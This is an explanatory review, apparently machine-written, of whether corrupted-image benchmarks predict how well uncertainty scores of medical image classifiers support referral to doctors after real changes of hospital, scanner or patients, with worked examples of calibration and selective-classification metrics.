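# Whether synthetic corruption benchmarks predict uncertainty quality under real clinical shift

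## Uncertainty as a reason to refer, and how clinical data shift

A medical image classifier is a computer program, usually a neural network, that assigns an image to a diagnostic class. For example, it might label a photograph of the retina "diabetic retinopathy" or "healthy". Hospitals would like to use classifiers to settle routine cases without a doctor, but every classifier makes mistakes, and a patient whose disease it misses may not get a second look. Uncertainty estimation addresses this problem by giving each prediction a confidence score that should be low when the prediction is likely to be wrong. The hospital then refers cases with low confidence, or equivalently high uncertainty, to a doctor.

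Referring cases based on uncertainty works only if the uncertainty score stays informative in the hospital that relies on it. That hospital must choose an uncertainty method before it has seen the classifier fail on its own patients, often without labelled images from the new scanner or clinic. Developers can blur, darken or add noise to their existing test images to imitate worse conditions. How well do results on these altered images predict what happens after a real change of scanner, hospital or patients?

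In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026), a retinal classifier referred the 73 most uncertain of 366 images from APTOS, the dataset that had supplied its training images, and missed no diseased eye among the rest. On a second dataset, DDR, the same model again referred about a fifth of the images but missed 519 cases among those it kept. Uncertainty ranked the DDR cases poorly, so rescaling the scores would not have fixed the ranking.

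### The referral step

*Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) tested referral on diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The network takes in a retinal photograph and produces one raw output per class. The softmax function turns these outputs into class probabilities, which are positive and add up to one, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. A further calculation gives a confidence score. Images that score below a threshold go to a doctor, and the automatic diagnosis stands for the rest.

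Leibig and colleagues ran each image through the network many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and used the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty. For one diseased eye, every run gave a disease probability of 1.0, so the spread was zero. For a healthy eye, which the network classified correctly, the average probability was 0.36 and the spread was 0.14. For a third image, which the network wrongly classified as diseased, the average was 0.68 and the spread was 0.27. With a threshold of 0.2 on the spread, the first two predictions would have been accepted and the third image sent to a doctor.

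The referral rate is the share of cases sent to a doctor, and the remaining cases are the retained cases. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, describe two ways to set the rate. A clinic can choose the lowest rate that meets a target, such as 95% accuracy on the retained cases. Or it can refer as many patients as its doctors have time to see, such as 20%, and accept the resulting accuracy. When Leibig and colleagues referred the most uncertain 20% of images, accuracy on the rest reached at least 90%, compared with about 87% when they removed the same number at random. This comparison shows that the gain came from the uncertainty score and not from having fewer cases.

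German breast screening already uses a form of referral. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 12 sites where software tagged 56.7% of 461,818 examinations as normal, flagged 1.5% as highly suspicious and left the rest unclassified for the radiologists. Radiologists still read the "normal" examinations, and found 20 cancers among the 154,891 in the group that used the software. A wrong prediction made with high confidence is a silent failure, because the case is not referred. If radiologists had skipped the examinations tagged normal, they would have missed those 20 cancers at that screening, although Eisemann and colleagues calculated that the detection rate would still have exceeded that of the control group.

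### Where the confidence score comes from

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, so an image with class probabilities of 0.93 and 0.07 gets a confidence of 0.93. It needs no computation beyond one pass through one ordinary network, and it is the usual baseline.

Dropout randomly switches off units of a network during training to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at test time, running the same image through the network repeatedly and averaging the results. Band and colleagues used five runs per image, while *Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels* used 50. A hospital can apply the method to an existing network if it was trained with dropout.

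A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Band and colleagues used three networks. Each additional network requires another full training run.

Mean-field variational inference replaces each weight in the network, normally a single number, with a bell curve that has its own mean and width. Training adjusts these curves so that networks drawn from them fit the data while the curves stay close to an initial assumption. "Mean-field" refers to the simplifying assumption that the weights vary independently of one another. At test time, the method draws several sets of weights and averages their predictions.

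Temperature scaling corrects the scores after training by dividing the network's raw outputs by one number, fitted on validation data. The aim is to improve calibration, which is how closely the network's confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. For a single network with two classes, scaling does not change how cases rank by uncertainty, so referring the most uncertain 20% selects the same patients with or without it. It does change which cases fall below a fixed threshold. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) points out that corrections of this type degrade when the data shift.

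These methods capture different sources of doubt. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data: a noisy photograph or a borderline case stays ambiguous however many images the network trains on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the model and its training, and it shows when several networks that fit the training data equally well disagree about an unfamiliar scan. An ordinary single network can express only the aleatoric part. For a model with variable weights θ, Band and colleagues write the total as a sum:

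H(E[p(y∣x,θ)]) = E[H(p(y∣x,θ))] + I(y;θ)

Here x is the image, y is the label, and E is an average over the weights. H is entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The left side, the entropy of the averaged prediction, is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the average entropy of the individual predictions, is the aleatoric part. The last term, the mutual information, measures how much the predictions disagree and is the epistemic part.

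Suppose both members of a two-network ensemble give a scan a 50% probability of disease. The total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one member gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is again 50% and the total again one bit, but about 0.92 of it is epistemic. Both scans should be referred to a doctor because the averaged prediction favors neither diagnosis, which is why referral usually relies on total uncertainty. For a model trained on DDR itself, referral by entropy or confidence cut the missed cases among retained images from 129 to 72, while mutual information, which measures only the epistemic part, did less well. However, Leibig and colleagues got better referral from the spread of dropout predictions than from the ordinary softmax output, so the total may not be the best choice for every model.

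The right way to judge an uncertainty estimate also depends on its purpose. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025), a study of fetal ultrasound, distinguishes an alarm for changed input data from a system that refers cases the model has probably misclassified. A referral system should be judged by the number of errors among the cases it leaves automated and the workload that referral creates.

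### What changes when data shift

A classifier learns p(y∣x), the probability of each label given an image. In the data, p(x) describes how often each kind of image appears, and p(y) describes how common each label is. Dataset shift means that at least one of these three distributions differs between training and use.

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, add a variable for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly and which the image measures imperfectly. This separates a change in the patients from a change in how they are imaged. They also distinguish tasks by the direction of causation. If a biopsy supplies the label for a photograph of a mole, editing the photograph would not change the label. The disease causes the image, so p(y) can change while the appearance of each class, p(x∣y), stays fixed. If a doctor grades the photograph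 instead, editing it could change the grade. The image then causes the label, so p(x) can change while p(y∣x) stays fixed.

The table shows the effect of each kind of shift when it occurs alone. Population shift has two rows because it covers both who the patients are and how common or severe the disease is among them. Castro and colleagues call a change in disease frequency "prevalence shift".

| Kind of shift | What differs | p(x) | p(y) | p(y∣x) |
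|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Pixels of existing test images, through software | Changes | Same | Can change |
| Acquisition | Scanner, protocol, image processing | Changes | Same | Can change |
| Population: patient traits | Age, sex, ethnicity | Changes | Can change | Same |
| Population: disease frequency | Share of patients with the disease | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Manifestation | Form the disease takes | Changes | Same | Changes |
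| Annotation | People or rules that assign labels | Same | Can change | Changes |

Raising the brightness of a stored chest X-ray is a corruption shift. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) made this and other alterations in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* and kept the original labels. Since the patients are the same, p(y) cannot change. Whether p(y∣x) changes is less settled. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) treats scanner and protocol differences as covariate shift, in which p(x) changes and p(y∣x) does not. This is a convenient simplification. Blur that erases tiny haemorrhages from a retinal photograph makes some diseased eyes look healthy, so the correct probability for such a picture changes, and a good confidence score should fall.

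Acquisition shift can be just as hard to see. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected data on 498 breast X-ray systems in the United Kingdom and found seven machine models, each running between two and seven versions of the workstation software, with further differences in image processing and dose. It cites an earlier study in which an AI system began to recall about four times as many cases after a processing upgrade whose effect on the images was hardly visible.

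The clearest numbers on population shift come from pneumonia. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) compared chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). If nothing else differed, Bayes' rule implies that the odds of pneumonia for a given image would be about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at the NIH. An NIH image scored at 50% by a model well calibrated at Mount Sinai would then have a true probability of about 2%. For an image scored at 98%, the true probability would be close to 50%, but it would not be referred because the model's confidence was high.

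Band and colleagues built a manifestation shift from retinal images. They trained on 33,545 photographs with at most moderate retinopathy and tested on 3,524 with severe or proliferative disease. These advanced cases can show signs that milder ones lack, such as bleeding into the gel that fills the eye. Every image in that test set is positive, so the label distribution p(y) changes along with the appearance of the disease.

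Annotation shift changes the label but not the image. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), an independent panel of radiologists regraded knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. Of 25 images that originally had the lowest grade, the panel moved 14 up by one grade and five by two or more. The classifier had predicted disease on three of those five, so predictions that were false alarms under the old labels became correct under the new ones. The panel graded higher overall, so different grading habits may explain the changes just as well as errors in the original labels. Labels also depend on their source. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) found that labels read from chest X-rays disagree with labels taken from the written reports, by amounts that vary by disease.

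Different kinds of shift need different corrections. Castro and colleagues note that reweighting can correct for a known change in disease frequency, but that manifestation and annotation shift can't be corrected without strong assumptions or new labels. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) reports that some corrections that work for acquisition shift fail when disease frequency changes, so confusing the kinds of shift is risky.

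### Real changes of hospital mix several shifts

Benchmarks often give a change of hospital a single name, even when several things change at once. Bungert and colleagues pooled three chest X-ray collections, held out either CheXpert or the NIH collection as the test domain, and called the result an acquisition shift. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) describes the move from CheXpert, which comes from Stanford, to the NIH images as a change of both technology and population. Labels can also differ. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) had to match findings across label sets to compare these collections, for instance by treating the NIH's "mass" and "nodule" as CheXpert's "lung lesion". The "country shift" of Band and colleagues, from American to Indian retinal images, likewise combines different patients, different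 cameras and noisier images.

The hospital systems that Zech and colleagues studied differed in much more than the frequency of pneumonia. Patients averaged 63 years old at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH. Curators labelled the Indiana images by hand from the reports, while two different language-processing programs labelled the other collections. A network trained to identify the source of an X-ray was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Pneumonia models were poorly calibrated when tested at a different site from the one they were trained on. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions match outcomes, was 0.047 for a model trained at Mount Sinai and tested at the NIH, and 10.4 for one trained at the NIH and tested at Mount Sinai. To isolate one cause, Zech and colleagues drew training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the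 two sites. When the rates were equal, the model did as well on Indiana's images as on new images from its training sites. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, it did better on new images from the training sites but not on Indiana's.

A hospital's data can also drift over time. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, set the recall threshold of a mammography system on data from 2016 and ran it at two London screening services from late 2023. The system recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%, even though it still ranked cancers above normal cases as well as before. They attribute the drift to newer machines, human readers who now recalled fewer healthy women, and a different mix of cases. Software could have made the 2016 mammograms look more like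 those from the newer machines, but it could not have reproduced the changes in the readers or the mix of cases.

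## How to score uncertainty and compare rankings of methods

A shift can damage one property of a score and leave another intact. The London mammography system, for example, still ranked cases well but recalled too many women. Researchers testing uncertainty therefore have to specify which property they are measuring. The three that matter for referral are calibration, ranking and the error left after referral. Ranking is good when wrong predictions get lower confidence than correct ones. The error left after referral is the share of retained cases that the classifier gets wrong, which depends on both the ranking and how many mistakes the classifier makes before any cases are referred.

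Suppose a classifier gets three of ten patients wrong. Score A gives every patient a confidence of 0.70. Score B gives 0.90 to the three errors and 0.99 to the seven correct predictions. Score A is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the predictions are correct, but it can't help the hospital choose which patients to refer. If the hospital refers three patients at random, the expected error rate among the other seven is still 30%. Score B is badly overconfident about the errors, but if the hospital refers the three patients with the lowest confidence, the predictions for the other seven are all correct.

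The table compares the two scores on the usual measures, defined below. A does better on ECE and the Brier score, and B does better on the other measures.

| Measure | Better when | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Lower | 0 | 0.28 |
| Brier score | Lower | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Error AUROC | Higher | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| AURC | Lower | 0.30 | 0.065 |
| AUGRC | Lower | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Expected error after referring three | Lower | 30% | 0% |

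### Calibration: ECE and the Brier score

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the number of cases, n_b is the number in bin b, and acc_b and conf_b are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. If the two values of score B fall in separate bins, the result is 0.3 × |0 − 0.90| + 0.7 × |1 − 0.99|, or about 0.28.

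That figure depends on the bins. With the 15 equal-width bins that *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses for image classifiers, 0.90 and 0.99 fall in separate bins, but with five they share a bin and ECE drops to 0.26. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), binning can also miss some forms of miscalibration altogether. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that ECE falls as the test set grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same. A model can therefore look worse calibrated at a small hospital than at a large one just because the small hospital has fewer test cases.

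A score averaged over all patients can also hide poor results for the patients who matter most. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested classifiers of clinical conditions and found much larger calibration errors for patients who had the condition than for those who did not. Changing the number of bins did not remove the difference.

The Brier score needs no bins. Let z_i be 1 if prediction i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let c_i be its confidence:

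Brier score = (1/N) Σ_i (c_i − z_i)²

*Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* reports the Brier score next to ECE and relies on the Brier score when the two disagree. The Brier score's weakness for referral is that it combines calibration and ranking in one number. In the example, the calibration penalty outweighs a perfect ranking, so the score that cannot guide referral gets the better Brier score. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the Brier score also requires a confidence that can be read as a probability. The spread of dropout predictions that Leibig and colleagues used is not a probability.

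Calibration still matters. If a hospital refers every patient with a confidence below 0.80 to a doctor, it will refer all ten patients under score A and none under score B. Score B is useful only to a hospital that refers a fixed share of patients or sets its threshold using cases with known errors.

### Ranking: the AUROC for detecting errors

The error AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half:

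Error AUROC = P(c_wrong < c_correct) + ½ P(c_wrong = c_correct)

A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. This differs from the AUC that medical studies usually report, which measures how well a classifier ranks diseased patients above healthy ones.

The error AUROC depends on the confidences only through their order. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) demonstrated this in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* with two models that made identical predictions on 10,000 simulated cases. One model was well calibrated, with confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other had the same confidences squeezed into the range 0.9 to 1, in the same order. ECE was 0.02 for the first and 0.45 for the second, but both had an error AUROC of 0.82.

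Bernhardt and colleagues then compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets: abdominal CT slices, colon tissue, kidney cells, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. The scores included the highest softmax probability, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and ConfidNet, an extra network that estimates how much probability the classifier gave to the true class. They trained each model five times and always used dropout in training, so that differences in training would not be mistaken for differences between scores. No method consistently beat the highest softmax probability. The result held with two other network architectures, though they left out three methods that took too much computation to retrain.

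Ensembles improved accuracy, for instance from 66.3% to 68.2% on kidney cells, but did not reliably improve error detection. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that better calibration does not necessarily bring better error detection, but they rely on earlier studies for the claim that methods such as ensembles are better calibrated. Their benchmark is therefore stronger evidence about methods reported to be well calibrated than about calibration on these six datasets. The softmax probability was also a respectable baseline, with an AUROC for detecting errors above 0.75 on every dataset.

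The main weakness of error AUROC is that it ignores how many errors there are. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) warns that a method can improve its error AUROC by making the classifier worse. Suppose a classifier makes 10 errors in 100 cases, with an error AUROC of 0.80. A new training method then turns a representative ten of its correct predictions into errors with very low confidence. The error AUROC rises to 0.90 because half of the errors are now trivial to spot. But a hospital that refers its ten least confident cases now catches only the new errors and misses all ten old ones, some of which it would have caught before.

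*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) therefore considers such comparisons fair only when the underlying classifier is the same. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) agrees, because different models misclassify different cases and so pose different detection problems. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) defends error AUROC with results from 523 classifiers of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The model with the highest error AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy, and the rank correlation between error AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, close to zero. So the measure does not reward inaccurate models in general. It could still mislead in a comparison of two particular methods, and reporting accuracy next to it is an easy safeguard.

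### The error left after referral: AURC and AUGRC

AURC averages the error among retained cases over all referral rates. Rank the N cases from most to least confident, and let R_k be the error rate among the k most confident:

R_k = (errors among the k most confident cases) / k

AURC = (1/N) Σ_k R_k, for k from 1 to N

With score B, R_k is zero for the first seven patients and then 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, which gives an AURC of 0.065. For tied cases, *ShiftGuard* uses the expected error rate under a random order, which gives score A an AURC of 0.30.

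AURC mixes the classifier's accuracy with the quality of its confidence score. If a classifier misclassifies 3% of patients and its confidence score is pure noise, its expected AURC is 0.03, less than half the value for score B, whose ranking is perfect. Bernhardt and colleagues avoided AURC because an ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network, so it can have a lower AURC without being better at detecting its own errors. Traub and colleagues note that subtracting the best AURC possible at a given accuracy does not fully solve the problem.

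Jaeger and colleagues see the mixture as an advantage. They argue that the aim is to prevent silent failures, and that it makes no difference to the patient whether the classifier avoids an error or a doctor catches it. Both positions are reasonable because they apply to different decisions. Error AUROC suits a choice between scores for one fixed classifier, while a hospital choosing a whole system needs a joint measure. The distinction is less clear for Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles, which change the predictions as well as the confidence.

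Traub and colleagues, a team that includes three of the four people who had recommended AURC in 2022, later found a different fault in it. An error at rank t enters every R_k from k = t onwards, so it contributes

(1/N) · (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N)

to the total. Among 1,000 patients, moving one error from the middle of the ranking to the very top multiplies its contribution by about 11. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) derives the equivalent weight for a continuous score, minus the logarithm of the share of cases with higher confidence, which grows without limit towards the top.

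A few confident errors can therefore decide a comparison. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Traub and colleagues found a method that was more accurate than Monte Carlo dropout and ranked its errors better, yet had a worse AURC. They traced this to a handful of the better-ranking method's 446 errors, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Medical labels can have the same problem, as the regraded knee X-rays showed.

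Their replacement, AUGRC, divides the errors among retained cases by the number of all cases instead of the number retained. Averaged over all referral rates, with a for accuracy, this gives

AUGRC = (1 − error AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

The second term is the lowest value possible at that accuracy, and the first is the amount added by imperfect ranking. Score B has only the second term, 0.045, while the value for score A is 0.105 higher because its ranking is useless. The measure equals half the probability that two randomly drawn cases are both errors or include exactly one error, which has the higher confidence. It always improves when accuracy or error AUROC improves and the other stays fixed. Moving an error from the middle of the ranking to the top only doubles its contribution.

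When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. AURC's extra weight on very confident errors comes from the smallest values of k, where a hospital would be referring almost everyone. No hospital would run a classifier that way, which weakens the argument that these errors deserve a heavy penalty because referral misses them.

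AUGRC still mixes accuracy with ranking and averages over referral rates that a given clinic would never use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes how a method can get a good average by doing well at referral rates of 30% to 50%, even if it does poorly at 20%. A clinic that can refer 20% of its patients should look at the error rate at 20% referral.

Simple error counts also do not distinguish a missed cancer from a false alarm. *UtilityBench* (2026), a paper on language models, proves that two systems with errors at the same ranks have the same AURC, however harmful those errors are. It also shows that AURC can give the better score to the system that is worse when errors are weighted by harm. AUGRC can account for harm, but only if the evaluator weights the errors accordingly instead of counting them equally.

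### Why AUC on retained cases can fall while accuracy rises

Some studies report the disease AUC of the retained cases instead of their error rate. The two can move in opposite directions. Take 100 patients, ten of them diseased, and a classifier that predicts disease above a probability of 0.5:

| Patients | Disease probability | Prediction | Referred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 healthy | 0.05 | Correct | No |
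| 10 healthy | 0.55 | Wrong | Yes |
| 7 diseased | 0.60 | Correct | Yes |
| 1 diseased | 0.95 | Correct | No |
| 2 diseased | 0.02 | Wrong | No |

Before referral, accuracy is 88%. The AUC is 0.80, because eight of the ten diseased patients have a higher predicted probability of disease than every healthy patient. Referring the 17 least certain patients leaves two errors among 83, so accuracy rises to 98%. But only three diseased patients remain, and two of them rank below every healthy patient, so the AUC falls to 0.33.

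Referral has removed the diseased patients whom the classifier ranked correctly but with little confidence, and left those it was confidently wrong about. The classifier misses two of the three diseased patients who remain. These two errors hardly affect accuracy alongside 81 correct predictions, but they involve most of the diseased group on which the AUC depends, so the falling AUC is a useful warning here.

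The effect is strongest when one class is rare. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, observed it on credit data in which 6.7% of borrowers fell into financial distress. When they used softmax confidence to choose which cases to retain, AUC fell from 0.861 to 0.738 as the target share of retained cases fell from 99% to 75%. AUC hardly changed on a dataset with equal numbers of cat and dog photographs. When they instead chose the range of probabilities to refer so as to improve AUC, it rose from 0.868 to 0.904 on the credit data. Across their datasets, rules designed for AUC gave lower accuracy on retained cases than the usual rules.

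The same divergence appears in retinal screening. For Monte Carlo dropout on Band and colleagues' Indian images, referring 70% of cases reduced AUC from 94.0% to 65.3% but raised accuracy from 86.8% to 88.2%. A study that reports only AUC can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that reports only accuracy.

### What it means for one benchmark to predict another

For a chosen measure, the claim that results on corrupted images predict results after a real shift can mean three things. The strongest claim is that the benchmark predicts the error level, so that an AURC of 0.08 on blurred images means about 0.08 at a new hospital. A weaker claim is that it predicts the order of the methods, even if all of them do worse at the hospital. The weakest is that it identifies the best method. A hospital choosing one method needs only the weakest claim, but a developer who says that a system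 will miss fewer than 2% of cases needs the strongest.

Spearman's rank correlation measures agreement about order. Rank n methods on both tests and let d_i be the difference between the two ranks of method i. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_i d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings of methods are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. If methods tie, each gets the average of their ranks, and the coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

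The loss from choosing by the benchmark, or selection loss, measures what a wrong choice costs. For a measure where lower is better,

Selection loss = (real-shift score of the method that is best on the benchmark) − (real-shift score of the method that is best under the real shift)

It is zero if the benchmark picks the right method, and it has the same units as the measure. The invented AURC values below show why a comparison needs both numbers.

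| Method | Corrupted images | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.084 |
| Q | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.083 |
| R | 0.070 | 0.100 | 0.082 |
| S | 0.075 | 0.110 | 0.081 |
| T | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| Spearman's ρ with corrupted images | – | 0.9 | −1 |
| Selection loss | – | 0.040 | 0.004 |

The benchmark ranks method P first. Its ranking is almost correct at hospital 1, but its one mistake is to place P above Q, when P's AURC is nearly twice Q's. At hospital 2 the ranking is exactly backwards, but this hardly matters because the methods perform so similarly there.

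Selection loss also needs to be compared with the loss from picking a method at random, which averages 0.044 at hospital 1 and 0.002 at hospital 2. By this comparison, the corruption benchmark is barely better than chance at hospital 1, despite a correlation of 0.9, and worse than chance at hospital 2.

A tougher baseline is the ordinary test set, which every developer already has. If in-distribution results predict the ranking of methods at a new hospital just as well, the corrupted images add no useful information. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) made this comparison for general robustness. Measurements on corrupted data carried much less information about natural shifts after adjustment for in-distribution accuracy. Calibration was a partial exception, because calibration on corrupted data predicted calibration on new data better than in-distribution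 calibration did.

### Near-ties and few training runs

Most comparisons of uncertainty methods include only a few, and a high correlation between two short rankings can easily be luck. Of the 120 ways to order five methods, 14 have a correlation of at least 0.7 with any given order, so two unrelated tests would agree at least that well about 12% of the time. Adding variants of the same method, such as Monte Carlo dropout scored by entropy and by softmax probability, lengthens the rankings without adding much independent evidence.

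Near-ties add to the problem because ranks don't show how large a difference is. In Traub and colleagues' results on BREEDS, another collection of photographs, five of the 13 scores had AUGRC values between 0.00686 and 0.00689 on in-distribution data. A gap of 0.00003 has no practical meaning, yet these five scores take up ranks four to eight. One of them, the softmax probability averaged over dropout runs, ranked third by AURC and tied for seventh by AUGRC.

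The BREEDS figures are averages over only two training runs, and a network retrained from a different random start gives a slightly different result. Suppose two methods truly differ by 0.002 in AURC and each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.004. If the variation is normally distributed, two runs per method put them in the wrong order 31% of the time. Five runs reduce this to 21%, and 20 runs to 6%. If such errors occur independently on both tests, the measured correlation between the rankings will tend to be too low, even when the true orders are identical. The correlation can instead be too high when a study uses the same few networks on both tests, because a lucky training run can then raise a method in both rankings.

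Bootstrapping shows how much a ranking depends on the test cases. The analyst draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, ranks the methods again, and repeats this hundreds of times. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (2019) recommends plotting the ranks from all the repetitions to show how much each method's rank varies. Traub and colleagues used 500 repetitions and found mostly stable rankings. However, they averaged over the same trained networks each time, so the procedure did not measure how the rankings would change if the networks were retrained.

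A significance test does not replace checking whether a ranking is stable across bootstrap samples. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (2018) found competitions in which the winner was significantly better than the runner-up but the ranking varied greatly between bootstrap samples, and others in which the ranking was stable but the winner was not significantly better. Traub and colleagues advise against choosing a single best score from ranks alone.

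Selection loss is less affected by near-ties, since confusing two almost equal methods adds almost nothing to it. But it also has a bias, because the method that looks best under the real shift often does so partly by chance. Its score is then too good, which makes the loss of every other choice too large. An analyst can reduce this bias by identifying the best method on half of the hospital's patients and computing the loss on the other half.

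## How corruption benchmarks are built and what they found

A developer can compute these measures for a new hospital only after doctors have labelled images from it. Corruption benchmarks need no new labels, because the developer alters test images that already have them and records how far performance falls. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set out the method that most of these benchmarks follow. The original method measured accuracy on everyday photographs, and other researchers later extended it to medical images and to uncertainty.

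### The ImageNet-C recipe

Hendrycks and Dietterich built the ImageNet-C test set by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital faults such as low contrast and JPEG compression. Each type has five severities, so every photograph appears in 75 altered versions. Developers should not train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network performs on corruptions absent from its training. For tuning, they supply four extra types, one for each group.

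Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does. The benchmark therefore divides a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that serves as a yardstick. If E_{s,c} is the classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A_{s,c} is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

CE_c = (E_{1,c} + … + E_{5,c}) / (A_{1,c} + … + A_{5,c})

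The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100%, and lower is better. A second version, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images, so it measures only the error that corruption adds.

The two versions can disagree. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of clean images and 40% of blurred images wrong, while AlexNet gets 40% and 60% wrong. The classifier's corruption error for blur is 40/60, or 67%, which looks robust. But blur adds 30 points to its error rate and only 20 to AlexNet's, so its relative corruption error is 150%. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, had a mean corruption error of 76.7% but a relative score of 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the apparent progress in robustness came from better accuracy on ordinary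 images.

Networks can still rank differently on corrupted images than on clean ones. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs (25.6% against 23.9%) but had a lower mean corruption error (73.4%).

Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. Nobody knows those frequencies, so the benchmark gives every type equal weight. ResNet-50's corruption error ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for a blur that imitates frosted glass. A clinic whose camera is often out of focus but never badly compresses its files would want different weights, and might prefer a different network.

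The ImageNet-C score also does not account for confidence. A network that is wrong with 51% confidence gets the same score as one that is wrong with 99% confidence, although only the first error is likely to be referred to a doctor.

### Two corruptions as operations on pixels

Let x be the value of a pixel in one colour channel, from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). Gaussian noise adds a separate random number ε to every value:

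x′ = clip(x + ε), where ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

The clip function sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. Contrast reduction instead pulls every value towards m, the average of its colour channel over the whole image:

x′ = clip(m + k(x − m))

A smaller k gives a flatter image. The table shows the settings in YAMLE, a machine-learning library that includes an adapted version of the ImageNet-C code.

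| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ, images wider than 64 pixels | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| σ, images up to 32 pixels wide | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| k, images wider than 64 pixels | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| k, images up to 32 pixels wide | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Severity is therefore only a label for a setting that somebody chose. Severity 3 noise is more than twice as strong on a large photograph as on a small one, and it does not necessarily do as much harm as a severity 3 change in contrast.

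The two operations also destroy information in different ways. A small haemorrhage in a retinal photograph might be 0.05 darker than the retina around it. Contrast reduction shrinks that difference to 0.02 at severity 1 and to 0.0025 at severity 5. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so rounding can erase the haemorrhage at severity 5. At milder settings, stretching the contrast again could recover most of the original.

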